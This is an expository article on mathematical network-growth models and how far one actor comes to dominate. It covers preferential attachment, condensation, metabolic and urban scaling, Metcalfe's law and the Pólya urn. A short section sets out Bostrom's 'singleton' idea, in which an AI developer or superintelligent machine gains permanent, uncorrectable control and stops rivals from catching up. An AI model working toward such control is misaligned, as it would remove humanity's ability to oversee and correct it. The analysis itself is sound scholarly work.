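# Network models of growth and whether one actor comes to dominate

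## Networks, growth and four degrees of dominance

Network models of growth describe mathematically how actors gain connections, users, territory or resources over time, when an actor's next gain depends on what it already holds and on its place among the others. The same equations appear in otherwise unrelated fields. *Fixation of leadership in non-Markovian growth processes* (Iyer, 2024) lists companies whose wealth helps them earn more, political policies competing for popularity, and the outgrowths of a young nerve cell, one of which becomes its axon. In each case one can ask whether a single contender comes out ahead, by how much, and for how long. These are separate questions, because some growth rules produce a leader that is never overtaken but whose share of the total shrinks towards zero.

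### Nodes, links and clusters

A network consists of nodes, which stand for actors or items, and links, which stand for the connections between them. A node's degree is the number of links it has. If five actors, A to E, form a ring, each linked to its two neighbours, there are five links and every node has degree 2. If the only links are instead those between A and each of the other four, the network is a star with four links. A has degree 4 and the others have degree 1, so the average degree is 1.6. A is the hub, a node whose degree is far above the average. If A, B and C are linked to one another and D is linked only to E, there are again four links, but no path leads from A to D.

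The ring and the star are connected, because a path runs between any two of their nodes. The last arrangement consists of two separate clusters (or components), so a product that starts at A and spreads only from neighbour to neighbour cannot reach D unless a link is added from C to D. A node's position also matters. Removing A from the ring leaves the other four nodes in a chain, while removing it from the star leaves them all disconnected from one another.

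An actor's share is the fraction it holds of a total, and it depends on which total is used. In the star, A touches all four links but holds only half of the link ends, because every link has two ends. Where links have a direction, as between web pages, counting incoming links removes the ambiguity.

Nodes also represent different things in different models. Network Science's *The Bridges of Königsberg*, a chapter of an online textbook, uses ten standard networks whose nodes include routers, web pages, power plants, telephone subscribers, scientific papers and the chemicals inside a bacterium. In models of competition, a node may be a firm, a web page, a territory or a user. If the nodes are firms, a dominant firm has a very high degree. If the nodes are users or territories, the firm or state is a label that spreads over them, and it dominates when nearly all of them carry its label, whatever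 their degrees. An AI company is a single node in a network of suppliers and customers, but a label on millions of nodes in a network of users. A theorem about one of these networks can't be applied to the other without further argument.

### Degree distributions and the size of hubs

The degree distribution of a network gives the fraction of nodes that have each degree k. Every node in the ring has degree 2, while in the star four fifths of the nodes have degree 1 and one fifth have degree 4. Many real networks are lopsided like the star. Network Science gives the example of a yeast network of 2,018 proteins, with 2,930 links between proteins that bind to each other. The average degree is 2.9, but almost half of the proteins have just one link and the best-connected protein has 92.

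Lopsided distributions often follow a power law, at least among the high degrees. The fraction of nodes with degree k is then roughly

$$p_k = C\,k^{-\tau},$$

where C is a constant that makes the fractions add up to one and τ is the tail exponent. (Network Science writes γ for this number, and Newman, in *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law*, writes α.) Each doubling of k divides the fraction by 2 to the power τ, so by 4 if τ is 2 and by 8 if τ is 3. The lower the exponent, the more room there is for very large hubs. In a web of a trillion pages with 4.6 incoming links each on average, links placed purely at random would leave effectively no page with 100 links or more. With a tail exponent of 2.1, the value Network Science reports for an early sample of the web, there would be more than four billion such pages.

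A short argument in Newman gives the size of the largest hub. Under a power law the fraction of nodes with degree above k is $(k/k_{min})^{-(\tau-1)}$, where $k_{min}$ is the smallest degree. In a network of N nodes the largest hub should sit about where this fraction has fallen to one node in N. Setting the two equal and solving for k gives

$$k_{max} \approx k_{min}\,N^{1/(\tau-1)}.$$

Dividing by N gives the fraction of the network that links to the hub. It changes as $N^{-(\tau-2)/(\tau-1)}$, which shrinks as N grows whenever τ is above 2. With a smallest degree of 1, the formula gives these values:

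| Tail exponent τ | Largest hub among 1 million nodes | Largest hub among 1 billion nodes |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1 | about 285,000 links (28%) | about 152 million links (15%) |
| 2.5 | 10,000 links (1%) | 1 million links (0.1%) |
| 3 | 1,000 links (0.1%) | about 32,000 links (0.003%) |

In the middle row, the network grows a thousandfold but the largest hub grows only a hundredfold, so the hub's share falls to a tenth of what it was. Most nodes have one or two links, so a hub with a million is very large by any ordinary standard, but 99.9 percent of the network has no direct link to it.

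These estimates are rough. For a sample of about 300,000 web pages, the formula predicts that the top page has about 95,000 incoming links, but it had 10,721. Network Science calls the two figures comparable, though the prediction is about nine times too high. The borderline at τ = 2 is firmer. There, the largest hub grows in proportion to the network. Below 2, it would need more links than there are nodes to link to, so large networks of that kind cannot exist unless the same two nodes may link repeatedly.

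A power law can also concentrate most of the total in a small share of the population without any one member holding most of it. Newman calculates that if wealth follows a power law with a tail exponent of 2.1, the richest fifth of the population holds about 86 percent of it, but in a large country that fifth is still millions of people.

### Lead, lasting lead, fixed share, takeover

Suppose a network grows from a thousand links to a million and then to a billion. The invented figures below show the largest node's size and its share of all links at each stage, under four outcomes that are often confused in discussions of dominance.

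| Outcome | 1,000 links | 1 million links | 1 billion links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary lead | A, 12% | B, 9% | C, 11% |
| Lasting lead | A, 10% | A, 1% | A, 0.1% |
| Condensation | A, 30% | A, 30% | A, 30% |
| Takeover | A, 60% | A, 95% | A, 99.9% |

A temporary lead can last a very long time. Oliveira's *Balls-in-bins with feedback and Brownian Motion* studies a process that can be read as two products competing for customers. Customers arrive one at a time, and the chance that the next one picks a product is proportional to $n^\beta$, where n is the number of customers the product already has. The returns exponent β measures how steeply an actor's growth rises with its own size. If β is one half or less, the two products keep overtaking each other forever. But if a product starts with a clear majority of t customers, the time it stays ahead grows as the cube of t when β is one quarter,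 and exponentially in t when β is exactly one half. One could watch such a market for decades and see a single unbroken lead, so a long lead is weak evidence of a permanent one.

A lasting lead means that after some moment the same actor stays largest forever. Galashin (2013), in *Existence of a persistent hub in the convex preferential attachment model*, calls such a node a persistent hub and proves that one appears with probability one in the Barabási–Albert model, the standard model of preferential attachment (the rule that a new link is more likely to go to a node that already has many). The definition does not require the leader to hold any particular share, and in that model the leader's share falls towards zero. The two competing products behave similarly when β lies between one half and 1. Oliveira describes this as a separate regime in which one product eventually leads for good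 while the shares even out. In an invented example for β = 3/4, the leader might have 5,500 of the first 10,000 customers and 50.5 million of the first 100 million. Its margin would grow from a thousand customers to a million, while its share would fall from 55 percent to 50.5.

Condensation, a term from physics, means that a fixed positive share of all links goes to one node, or to a vanishingly small group of nodes, as the network grows without limit. *Critical phenomena in complex networks* (2007) describes both versions in models where nodes differ in fitness. A node's fitness is its own attractiveness, which multiplies the pull of its degree. The links may gather on the few fittest nodes, which need not be large individually, or on a single node whose fitness exceeds a critical value.

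Even a node that reaches a positive share may not keep it. In *Extensive Condensation in a model of Preferential Attachment with Fitnesses* (2018), individual nodes become linked to a positive fraction of the network, each perhaps only for a limited time, as ever fitter nodes arrive. *Dynamics of condensation in growing complex networks* (2008) reports a single winner that lasts for a very long time and is not necessarily the best node. The four outcomes therefore do not fall in a simple order, since a node can hold a lasting lead without a positive share, and a node with a positive share can lose it to another.

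Condensation is also a strict condition only where newcomers keep arriving. Among a fixed set of five companies, the largest always holds at least a fifth, so it is more useful to ask whether there is coexistence, meaning that two or more companies keep a positive share in the long run.

In a takeover, one actor's share of the whole tends to 100 percent. Iyer calls this a "weak monopoly" and uses "monopoly" for the stricter case in which only one contender keeps growing without limit. Under a weak monopoly, the rivals' customers might increase from a thousand to a million while the leader's increase from a million to a trillion, whereas in a monopoly the rivals eventually stop gaining customers for good. According to Oliveira, monopoly is certain for the two products when β is above 1 and impossible otherwise. *Persistence of hubs in growing random networks* (Banerjee and Bhamidi, 2020) describes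 the network counterpart, in which every new node after some step links to the same existing node.

The literature uses its terms inconsistently. The review *Nonequilibrium Statistical Mechanics of the Zero-Range Process and Related Models* applies "condensation" both to a node with a finite fraction of the links and to a node linked to nearly all the others, so a report of condensation may refer to a takeover or to something much weaker.

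### Measuring concentration

Economists and competition authorities usually summarise shares with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, or HHI, which is the sum of the squared market shares. For three firms with 50, 30 and 20 percent it is

$$50^2 + 30^2 + 20^2 = 2{,}500 + 900 + 400 = 3{,}800.$$

The index reaches its maximum of 10,000 when a single firm has the whole market, and it approaches zero when many small firms divide the market evenly. Squaring gives large firms extra weight, so the leader here, with half the market, accounts for about two thirds of the index. Writing shares as fractions instead of percentages gives the same market a score of 0.38 on a scale from near 0 to 1.

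The index is easier to picture as a number of equal firms, which is 10,000 divided by the score. Ten equal firms score 1,000 in the Minneapolis Fed's *A widget example of the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* (2000), and 10,000 divided by 1,000 is ten. The market with shares of 50, 30 and 20 percent scores 3,800, so it is as concentrated as one with about 2.6 equal firms. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* (2024), the American agencies generally consider a market moderately concentrated between 1,000 and 1,800 points and highly concentrated above 1,800. The upper threshold corresponds to about five and a half equal firms, which is far from a takeover by one firm.

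The index is also a useful check on impressions of size. Suppose ten web sites each hold 6 percent of all links, with the remaining 40 percent scattered over millions of small sites. Each of the ten is a huge hub, but the index is only about 360, roughly what it would be if 28 sites held equal shares of all links.

The index has two limitations as a measure of dominance. First, it can give similar scores to markets where the leader's position is quite different. A market with one firm at 60 percent and forty firms at 1 percent each scores 3,640, close to the 3,800 of the three-firm market above. Second, it measures shares at one moment and doesn't record which firm holds them, so it would stay at 3,800 whether the three firms swapped places every year or the same firm led for a century.

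### The singleton

Interest in takeover extends beyond competition policy because people worry that one AI developer or one state could gain permanent control. The usual term for this outcome, "singleton", comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom 2005) defines it as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. This agency could prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, from inside or outside, and exert effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. The definition is deliberately broad and could cover a democratic world republic, a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine, or a moral code that everyone follows and enforces.

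Bostrom thinks a good singleton could end arms races and solve other coordination problems that independent powers may be unable to solve. The danger is that a bad singleton would face no outside correction, whereas a badly run state today may fall behind its rivals, lose its people to emigration or import better ideas from abroad. With good enough surveillance and other security technology, a singleton might remain stable forever. Bostrom thinks it more likely than not that one will eventually form, partly because human organisation has grown from bands to chiefdoms to nation states and international bodies. This argument extrapolates far beyond the data, and he calls the question open.

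Whether an actor is a singleton depends on its control, which market share does not measure. A company could serve 99 percent of the world's AI users and still not be a singleton, so long as a government could tax it or break it up. Conversely, a singleton might leave most wealth in other hands. Bostrom describes an agency that gains a decisive lead through a breakthrough in AI or molecular nanotechnology and then uses its superiority to stop others from catching up. Network models of growth can give conditions under which a lead widens, holds or fades by itself. Stopping others is a different kind of step, because the models of Galashin and Oliveira apply the same growth rule to every actor forever, and Bostrom's leader would change the rule. Even a temporary lead could be enough to do this, if it lasted until the leader could act on it.

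## How a network's structure sets the returns to size

The simplest growth rule leaves out chance and makes an actor's growth depend only on its own size. Write x for that size, which could be a number of users, a stock of capital or a body mass. Then

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = a\,x^{\beta},$$

where a sets the speed and β is the returns exponent. Doubling an actor's size multiplies its growth by 2 to the power β, so by 1.41 if β is 0.5, by 2 if β is 1 and by 2.83 if β is 1.5. Whether a larger actor pulls away depends on its growth relative to its size, which is $a\,x^{\beta-1}$. This falls with size when β is below 1 and rises with size when β is above 1.

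### Three regimes

Dividing both sides by $x^\beta$ and integrating from a starting size $x_0$ gives, for any β other than 1,

$$x(t) = \left[x_0^{1-\beta} + (1-\beta)\,a\,t\right]^{1/(1-\beta)}.$$

When β is exactly 1 the solution is ordinary exponential growth, $x_0 e^{at}$. Below 1, the bracket increases steadily and x ends up growing as a power of time, which is slower than exponential. Above 1, the bracket shrinks, and x becomes infinite at the moment the bracket reaches zero:

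$$t^* = \frac{1}{(\beta-1)\,a\,x_0^{\beta-1}}.$$

Two actors start at size 2 and size 1, with a = 1 for both. Their sizes change as follows, with the ratio in brackets.

| Time | β = 0.5 | β = 1 | β = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 and 1 (2) | 2 and 1 (2) | 2 and 1 (2) |
| 1 | 3.7 and 2.3 (1.63) | 5.4 and 2.7 (2) | 23.3 and 4 (5.8) |
| 1.4 | 4.5 and 2.9 (1.55) | 8.1 and 4.1 (2) | about 19,800 and 11.1 (about 1,800) |
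| 10 | 41.1 and 36 (1.14) | about 44,100 and 22,000 (2) | no solution |

At β = 0.5, the larger actor's margin grows from 1 to about 5, but its share falls from 67 percent to 53 percent and tends towards one half. At β = 1, the shares never change. At β = 1.5, the larger actor becomes infinite at t = 1.41, when the smaller one is only about 11.7. The smaller actor would also have become infinite, at t = 2, but the larger actor's share has already reached 100 percent by then. For Oliveira's two products, the boundary for takeover is also β = 1, but chance helps to decide which product wins.

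The value of a also matters. If one actor's a is 10 percent higher, the ratio of their sizes settles at 1.21 when β = 0.5 and at about 2.6 when β = 0.9. At β = 1 the ratio grows without limit, whichever actor was larger at the start. Above 1, a head start matters more, but a fast enough rival can still overcome it. At β = 1.5, an actor that starts at half the size of the other wins if its a is more than 1.41 times as high. These results assume that each actor grows without spillovers from its rivals.

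### Supply networks and the 3/4 exponent

The best-known exponent below 1 comes from biology. In 1932 the animal scientist Max Kleiber compared the resting metabolic rates of animals from a dove to a steer, that is, the energy they use per unit of time at rest. He found that the rate rises as body mass to the power 0.74, which he later rounded to 3/4. An animal 16 times as heavy as another therefore uses only about 8 times as much energy. In 1997 Geoffrey West, James Brown and Brian Enquist derived the 3/4 from the geometry of blood vessels. Savage, Deeds and Fontana (2008), in *Sizing Up Allometric Scaling Theory*, set out the assumptions in full. In outline the derivation goes like this:

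1. Vessels branch repeatedly on the way from the heart to the capillaries. Capillaries have the same size and flow in every species, so the metabolic rate B is proportional to their number, N.
2. The network has to reach the whole body. A vessel of length l serves a volume of roughly l³, and the volumes served at each level must add up to the same body. If every vessel splits into n branches, each branch is therefore shorter than its parent by a factor of $n^{1/3}$.
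3. Natural selection has minimised the energy lost in pumping. In large vessels, where the blood pulses, this keeps the total cross-section the same before and after each split.
4. The blood at each level fills a volume equal to total cross-section times length, so most of it sits in the long vessels near the heart. The longest vessel is about $N^{1/3}$ times as long as a capillary, and total blood volume therefore rises as $N \times N^{1/3} = N^{4/3}$.
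5. Blood volume is proportional to body mass M. It follows that M rises as $B^{4/3}$, and B as $M^{3/4}$.

Feeding 8 times as many capillaries thus takes 16 times as much blood, because the supply lines get longer as well as more numerous. *Physical Approaches to Metabolic Scaling in Living Systems* (Ilker, Hinczewski and colleagues, 2026) reviews a rival model by Banavar, Maritan and Rinaldo that reaches the same exponent but assumes almost nothing about anatomy. If a centre feeds sites spread evenly through a volume, doubling the distance to the edge gives 8 times as many sites. Deliveries also travel twice as far on average, so there is 16 times as much material in transit.

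Most of the criticism concerns step 3. In small vessels friction dominates, and minimising it makes the total cross-section widen at each split. Every level then holds the same volume of blood, and *Re-examination of the "3/4-law" of Metabolism* finds that smooth flow throughout the network would give an exponent of about 1. *The Dynamic Origin of Kleiber's Law* (2026) generalises the calculation, and its exponent depends only on the branching rule and the number of dimensions. If a parent vessel's radius to the power p equals the sum of its branches' radii to the power p, the steps above give an exponent of 3p/(6 + p) in three dimensions, which is 3/4 for p = 2 and 1 for p = 3. Real bodies contain both kinds of vessel, and Savage and colleagues show that the original model gives exactly 3/4 only for infinitely large animals, and 0.81 over the range of real mammals. The model's exponent is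 also higher for small mammals than for large ones, whereas the measured exponent is lower, at about 0.66 for mammals under 10 kilograms.

The data do not support one universal exponent either. In the modern measurements that Ilker and colleagues compile, the best fit is 0.73 for mammals, 0.66 for birds and 0.80 for cold-blooded animals. Across all life, from bacteria to whales, it is about 1. Scaling is clearly sublinear within mammals and within birds, but the explanation is still unsettled, and the exponent depends on which organisms are grouped together.

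Metabolism is also not the same thing as growth, since a body spends energy on upkeep before it can add mass. If upkeep is proportional to size, the growth equation becomes

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = a\,x^{\beta} - b\,x.$$

For β below 1, growth stops at the size $(a/b)^{1/(1-\beta)}$, which is how the theory explains why adult animals have a typical size. With a = 1, b = 0.1 and β = 0.5, the two actors from the table both end up at 100. For β above 1, the size at which income equals upkeep is a threshold. With β = 1.5 and b = 1.2 the threshold is 1.44, so the actor of size 2 grows without limit while the actor of size 1 shrinks. Both outcomes are therefore sharper than they are without upkeep. The outcome for β below 1 has some ecological support. According to Ilker and colleagues, models of competing species with production exponents below 1 are more likely to have stable, coexisting populations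 as the number of species rises.

### Cities and social contacts

Contacts between people can push a scaling exponent above 1. If each person in a population of N knows a fixed number of others, total contacts grow in proportion to N. But if the average number of contacts per person grows as $N^{\delta}$, the total grows as $N^{1+\delta}$.

Bettencourt, Lobo and colleagues (2007), in *Growth, innovation, scaling, and the pace of life in cities*, argued that cities work this way. *A synergetic perspective on urban scaling, urban regulatory focus and their interrelations* summarises their scheme, which is based on data from the United States, Germany and China. The exponent is below 1 for infrastructure, about 1 for individual needs such as housing, and above 1 for the products of social interaction. *Superlinear Scaling for Innovation in Cities* (2008) lists fitted values including 0.83 for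 road surface, 1.12 for total wages, 1.15 for GDP and 1.27 for new patents. An exponent of 1.15 means that a city twice as large produces about 11 percent more per head.

*The Origins of Scaling in Cities* (Bettencourt, 2013) derives the exponent relating a city's output to its population from geometry. Suppose N people live on an area A and each meets others at a rate proportional to the density, N/A. Total social output is then proportional to N²/A. If the area were fixed, output would grow as N², but cities spread as they grow. Bettencourt assumes that they spread until what a person gains from contacts just covers the cost of travelling across the city, which is proportional to its diameter, $A^{1/2}$. Setting N/A proportional to $A^{1/2}$ makes A rise as $N^{2/3}$, and output as $N^{4/3}$.

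This is too steep, and the reason Bettencourt gives is that people meet along streets and other infrastructure rather than evenly over the land. If the length of road per person equals the average distance between neighbours, $(A/N)^{1/2}$, total road area rises as $N^{5/6}$. Putting road area in place of land area gives

$$Y \propto \frac{N^2}{N^{5/6}} = N^{7/6},$$

an exponent of about 1.17. A city with 64 times the population of another would have 16 times the land, 32 times the road area and 128 times the output, so twice the output per head.

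Bettencourt's fitted exponent for roads in American metropolitan areas is 0.849, close to the predicted 0.833. For economic output it is 1.126, with a 95 percent interval from 1.103 to 1.149. The whole interval is above 1, but it excludes the theory's prediction of 1.167. Other studies report exponents from 1.01 to 1.33 for socioeconomic outputs, a range so wide that it hardly tests the theory. Telephone records provide better evidence for the mechanism. *The scaling of human interactions with city size* (2012) finds that people in larger Portuguese cities have more contacts each, with exponents of 1.13 to 1.24 for total contacts when one-way calls are included. The sample covers only about a fifth of the population.

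But other mechanisms give similar exponents, so a fit to 1.15 isn't enough to identify the mechanism. *Superlinear Scaling for Innovation in Cities* gets a reasonable range of exponents from a model in which innovation comes from ties between socially distant people, and *Mathematical models to explain the origin of urban scaling laws* (2021) reviews several more models. The exponent also varies between countries. *Computational Socioeconomics* (2019) cites about 1.15 for the Netherlands but only mild deviations from 1 in England and Wales. *Modeling cities* (2019) objects that Bettencourt's approach does not explain the large fluctuations and variety among real cities, which matter a good deal for predicting what happens to a particular city.

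### The value of a communication network

The largest exponents come from communication networks. Around 1980 Robert Metcalfe, the inventor of the Ethernet standard for linking computers, began telling customers that a network's value grows as the square of its number of users. Each of n users can reach n − 1 others, which makes n(n − 1) possible connections, or nearly n² when n is large. Under Sarnoff's law, an older rival, value is proportional to n, as for a broadcaster and its audience. Under Reed's law, value grows faster than Metcalfe proposed, in proportion to 2 to the power n, the number of groups that n users could form.

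Briscoe, Odlyzko and Tilly (2006), in *Metcalfe's Law Is Wrong*, blamed the square law for the dot-com companies' rush to grow at the expense of profit, since it set quadratic value against costs that presumably rose in a straight line. Their main objection, in the passages that *Metcalfe's Law overestimates value* (2006) quotes, is that the connections are not all equally valuable. One way to allow for this, which *Exploring Network Economics* (2011) describes, is to rank the other users by their value to a given person and apply Zipf's law, under which the second is worth half as much as the first, the third a third as much, and so on. The total for one person is

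$$1 + \tfrac12 + \tfrac13 + \dots + \tfrac1n \approx \log n,$$

and for all n users it is about n log n. When a network grows from a thousand users to a million, value per user roughly doubles under this rule. Under Metcalfe's law it rises a thousandfold.

The two rules give very different results in the growth equation. Suppose two networks start with 2,000 and 1,000 users, and each gains users in proportion to its value. Under n², the larger becomes infinite when the smaller has doubled. Under n log n, the larger has 4 million users when the smaller reaches 1 million, and 8 billion when the smaller reaches 1 billion. The larger network's share still tends to 100 percent, because percentage growth rises with size, but so slowly that the networks would run out of people to add first.

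The critics also argued that under Metcalfe's law any two networks should interconnect. Joining networks of m and n users creates mn new connections for each side, so both gain equally, yet large networks often refuse to join. Van Hove (2014) shows that this argument is flawed and treats the choice between the laws as an empirical matter. Simulations don't settle it, because in *On the Value of a Social Network* (2008) the value of random networks lies between n log n and n².

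Tests on real companies have measured value by revenue. Metcalfe fitted the square law to Facebook's revenue in 2013, and Zhang, Liu and Xu (2015), in *Tencent and Facebook Data Validate Metcalfe's Law*, found that it fit better than the other three laws for both Facebook and the Chinese company Tencent. With more years of data, Zhang and Xu (2023), in *Facebook and Tencent Data Fit a Cube Law Better than Metcalfe's Law*, found that a cube law fit better still. Their data covered Facebook from 2004 to 2020 and Tencent from 2003 to 2019. The errors below are percentages of the range of revenue.

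| Value proportional to | Effect of growing from 1 to 2 million users | Error, Facebook | Error, Tencent |
|---|---|---|---|
| n | × 2 | 14.8 | 16.9 |
| n log n | × 2.1 | 14.3 | 16.4 |
| n² | × 4 | 5.7 | 10.9 |
| n³ | × 8 | 2.6 | 8.5 |
| n⁴ | × 16 | 6.8 | 7.7 |

The exponent rises as years are added, so it probably reflects something other than network size, although at face value it refutes the critics by a wide margin. Between 2018 and 2019 Tencent's users fell from 1.91 to 1.89 billion while its revenue rose from 45 to 54 billion dollars. No law in which value simply rises with the number of users can produce that result. Van Hove (2016), in *Metcalfe's Law and Network Quality*, points out that a network may also become more valuable because it offers more services. Users, services and advertising income all rose over the same years, and a curve that depends only on n attributes the whole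 increase in value to n. For the smaller networks Weibo and LinkedIn, Zhang and Xu find that n² or n log n fits best, depending on the period.

### From users' value to the owner's growth

Even if a network's value did rise as n², its owner need not grow with β = 2. The owner has to turn some of that value into revenue, keep part of the revenue after costs, and spend it on something that brings in more users. Each step can lower the exponent. For instance, if the number of new users rises only as the square root of the amount spent to attract them, value proportional to n² leads to growth proportional to n, and the larger network's share stays constant.

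The Facebook and Tencent figures illustrate the gap. Zhang and Xu find that costs rose roughly as the cube of the number of users, just as revenue did, so much of the apparent return to size went on running the business. And the number of users followed an S-shaped curve, which obeys

$$\frac{dn}{dt} = v\,n\left(1 - \frac{n}{p}\right),$$

where p is the ceiling and v the initial growth rate. When n is small this is growth with β = 1, and after that it slows down. In the same companies and the same years, then, revenue rose as about the cube of users while users never grew faster than in proportion to their own number.

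The returns to size also depend on who controls the links. Anyone with an email address can write to anyone else with one, so a small provider's customers can reach as many people as a large provider's. The square law may therefore hold for email as a whole without giving any provider an advantage. A network owner that refuses to interconnect keeps the returns to size for itself. It may refuse even when a connection would benefit both sets of users, hoping that the rival's users will switch.

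### Finite resources and misleading exponents

No real actor becomes infinite, so a shortage of people, land or money always ends superlinear growth. What counts for dominance is how far apart the actors have drifted by then. Suppose the actors of size 2 and 1 follow the growth equation until their combined size reaches 100, and then stop. The larger starts with 67 percent of the total and finishes with these shares:

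| β | Larger actor's final share |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 53% |
| 1 | 67% |
| 1.15 | 76% |
| 1.5 | 94% |
| 2 | 98% |

An exponent slightly above 1 therefore does little to help the larger actor take over within any realistic amount of growth. At β = 1.15, the smaller actor would have grown about five millionfold by the time the larger became infinite. *Asymptotic burnout and homeostatic awakening* treats cities as a special case with unbounded growth because their outputs scale superlinearly. The equation allows unbounded growth, but how far a real city could pull ahead depends on its limit, and limits are hard to estimate in advance from a growth curve. For example, the 2015 fit put Facebook's maximum at 1.45 billion users, but it had 2.8 billion by 2020.

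A second problem is that researchers usually estimate the exponents by comparing many cities or animals at one date, whereas the growth equation describes one actor over time. If a city's output is $Y_0(t)\,N^{1.15}$ and the baseline $Y_0$ rises by 3 percent a year with national prosperity, a city whose population grows by 1 percent a year will increase its output by about 4.15 percent a year. Estimating the exponent from that city's history alone would give 4.15, although size contributed only 1.15. *On the relation between transversal and longitudinal scaling in cities* reports this pattern in Brazil, where the exponent across cities stayed nearly constant from 1998 to 2014 while the baseline kept rising.

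Keuschnigg (2019), in *Scaling trajectories of cities*, measured how much scaling across labour markets can differ from scaling within each market over time, using the wages of 1.12 million men in 73 Swedish labour markets between 1990 and 2012. Across the labour markets in 2012, total wages rose as the size of the male workforce to the power 1.04. Following each market through time gave an average exponent of 1.82. Adjusting for national growth, education, work experience and migration lowered that average to 1.09, which is still more than twice as far above 1 as the 1.04 found across markets. The pattern was also much less reliable in places with fewer than about 75,000 inhabitants than in the large cities.

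Animals show the same discrepancy. The exponent across adult birds of different species is 0.66, but Ilker and colleagues report that in growing turkeys and quail it starts above 1 and later falls below 1.

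## Growth in proportion to existing links

When β = 1, every actor's share stays the same, provided that growth is smooth and nobody new enters. The Barabási–Albert model keeps the proportional rule but drops both conditions, since links go to nodes by chance and a new node arrives at every step. A node's chance of getting the next link is proportional to its degree raised to the power α, the attachment exponent, which is exactly 1 in this model.

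### Origins of the rule

The rule is older than network science. Simkin and Roychowdhury's *Re-inventing Willis* traces it to the statistician Udny Yule, who used it in the 1920s to explain the botanist John Willis's data on the number of species in each genus. If every species is equally likely to split in two, a genus with ten species gains new ones ten times as fast as a genus with one. The economist Herbert Simon generalised the idea in 1955. According to *Comparison of the Research Effectiveness of Chemistry Nobelists and Fields Medalist Mathematicians* (2014), Simon fitted it to city sizes, incomes, word frequencies and the number of papers scientists publish, as well as to species. *The shortest path to complex networks* credits Derek de Solla Price with first applying it to growing networks, in 1976.

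In *Emergence of Scaling in Random Networks* (1999), Barabási and Albert arrived at the same rule while trying to explain hubs on the web and among film actors. Barabási recalls in *Rich Get Richer* that the idea came to him during a fifteen-minute walk in Porto, and that Albert confirmed it by computer within hours. *Statistical Laws in Complex Systems* (2024) attributes the paper's great influence partly to timing, because the internet was then producing large networks and the data to study them.

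### The algorithm and the square-root law

The model has three steps:

1. Start with a few nodes.
2. Add one new node, which brings m links.
3. Attach each of these links to an existing node, chosen with probability equal to its degree divided by the sum of all degrees. Then return to step 2.

Suppose m = 1 and the network is a chain A–B–C. B has two of the four link-ends, so a newcomer D links to B with probability one half, and to A and C with probability one quarter each. B's share of the link-ends stays at one half (three of six) if it gets the link, and drops to one third (two of six) if it doesn't.

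For the general case, let t be the number of nodes added so far. The network has about mt links and 2mt link-ends. Each of the m new links goes to a node of degree k with probability k/(2mt), so on average

$$\frac{dk}{dt} = m \cdot \frac{k}{2mt} = \frac{k}{2t}.$$

A node that arrived at step $t_i$ started with m links, and the solution is therefore

$$k_i(t) = m\left(\frac{t}{t_i}\right)^{1/2}.$$

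When each new node adds one link (m = 1), the node added at step 100 has about 10 links by step 10,000, and the node added at step 2,500 has about 2.

The tail exponent follows directly. Nodes with more than k links are those that arrived before step $m^2t/k^2$, and they make up a fraction $m^2/k^2$ of the network. Differentiating gives the fraction with degree close to k,

$$p_k \approx \frac{2m^2}{k^3},$$

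so τ = 3, whatever the value of m. This calculation replaces chance by averages. The exact result for m = 1, which Godrèche, Grandclaude and Luck (2009), in *Statistics of leaders and lead changes in growing networks*, derive, is 4/(k(k+1)(k+2)). Two thirds of the nodes have a single link and a sixth have two, and for large k the fraction again falls as k to the power −3.

Barabási and Albert tested whether their model needs both growth and preferential attachment. When new nodes linked to existing ones uniformly at random, nodes with many links became exponentially rare. If each new node added one link (m = 1), the largest hub in a network of a million nodes would have only about 20 links. When they kept preferential attachment but fixed the number of nodes, the degrees followed a power law at first, but this pattern disappeared as links accumulated, until every node was connected to every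 other.

Newcomers can favour popular nodes without knowing which nodes are popular. Vazquez (2026) argues in *Local network growth* that preferential attachment emerges at large scale from simpler local rules, such as linking to a neighbour of a randomly chosen node. Godrèche and colleagues simulate a version that reproduces preferential attachment exactly. A newcomer picks one of the n existing nodes at random and tosses a coin. On heads it links to that node, and on tails it links to the node that its pick joined on arrival. A node of degree k gets the link on heads if it is picked itself, and on tails if any of the k − 1 later nodes that joined it is picked. Its total chance is k/(2n), which is proportional to its degree.

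### The oldest hub's share

By the square-root law with m = 1, the oldest node has about √n links in a network of n nodes. The network has about 2n link-ends, so the node's share is

$$\frac{\sqrt{n}}{2n} = \frac{1}{2\sqrt{n}}.$$

| Nodes | Links of the oldest node | Share of link-ends |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 5% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 0.5% |
| 1 million | 1,000 | 0.05% |
| 1 billion | about 31,600 | 0.0016% |

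The share is the same for larger m, because m multiplies both the node's links and the total. The most connected node has a somewhat larger share than the table shows, because it is whichever early node was luckiest. In simulations by Godrèche and colleagues, its degree averages about 2√n. In a network of a million nodes, that is about 2,000 links, or 0.1 percent of all link-ends. This is a thousand times the average node's degree of 2, but far too little to dominate the network.

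In this model, well-connected nodes keep gaining links, but their share of all links shrinks. One end of every new link attaches to the new node, so existing nodes can gain only the other end. They gain these in proportion to the links they already have, which means an old node's links grow in percentage terms at half the rate of the whole network. The example with B showed the same thing on a small scale.

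### A fixed field of rivals

The Pólya urn models growth without newcomers. An urn starts with one black and one white ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back and adds another of the same colour, repeating this indefinitely. The colours stand for two rivals, and each rival's chance of gaining the next ball equals its current share of the balls.

| Draw | First run: ball drawn, then contents | Chance | Second run: ball drawn, then contents | Chance |
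|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | White; 1 black, 2 white | 1/2 | White; 1 black, 2 white | 1/2 |
| 2 | White; 1 black, 3 white | 2/3 | White; 1 black, 3 white | 2/3 |
| 3 | Black; 2 black, 3 white | 1/4 | White; 1 black, 4 white | 3/4 |
| 4 | Black; 3 black, 3 white | 2/5 | White; 1 black, 5 white | 4/5 |

Multiplying the chances gives 1/30 for the first run and 1/5 for the second. But six different orders of drawing lead to three balls of each colour, each with probability 1/30, so an even split also has a probability of 1/5. The other three possible results each have a probability of 1/5 too. *First Passage Properties of the Pólya Urn Process* (Antal, Ben-Naim and Krapivsky, 2010) shows that all possible compositions are equally likely after any number of draws.

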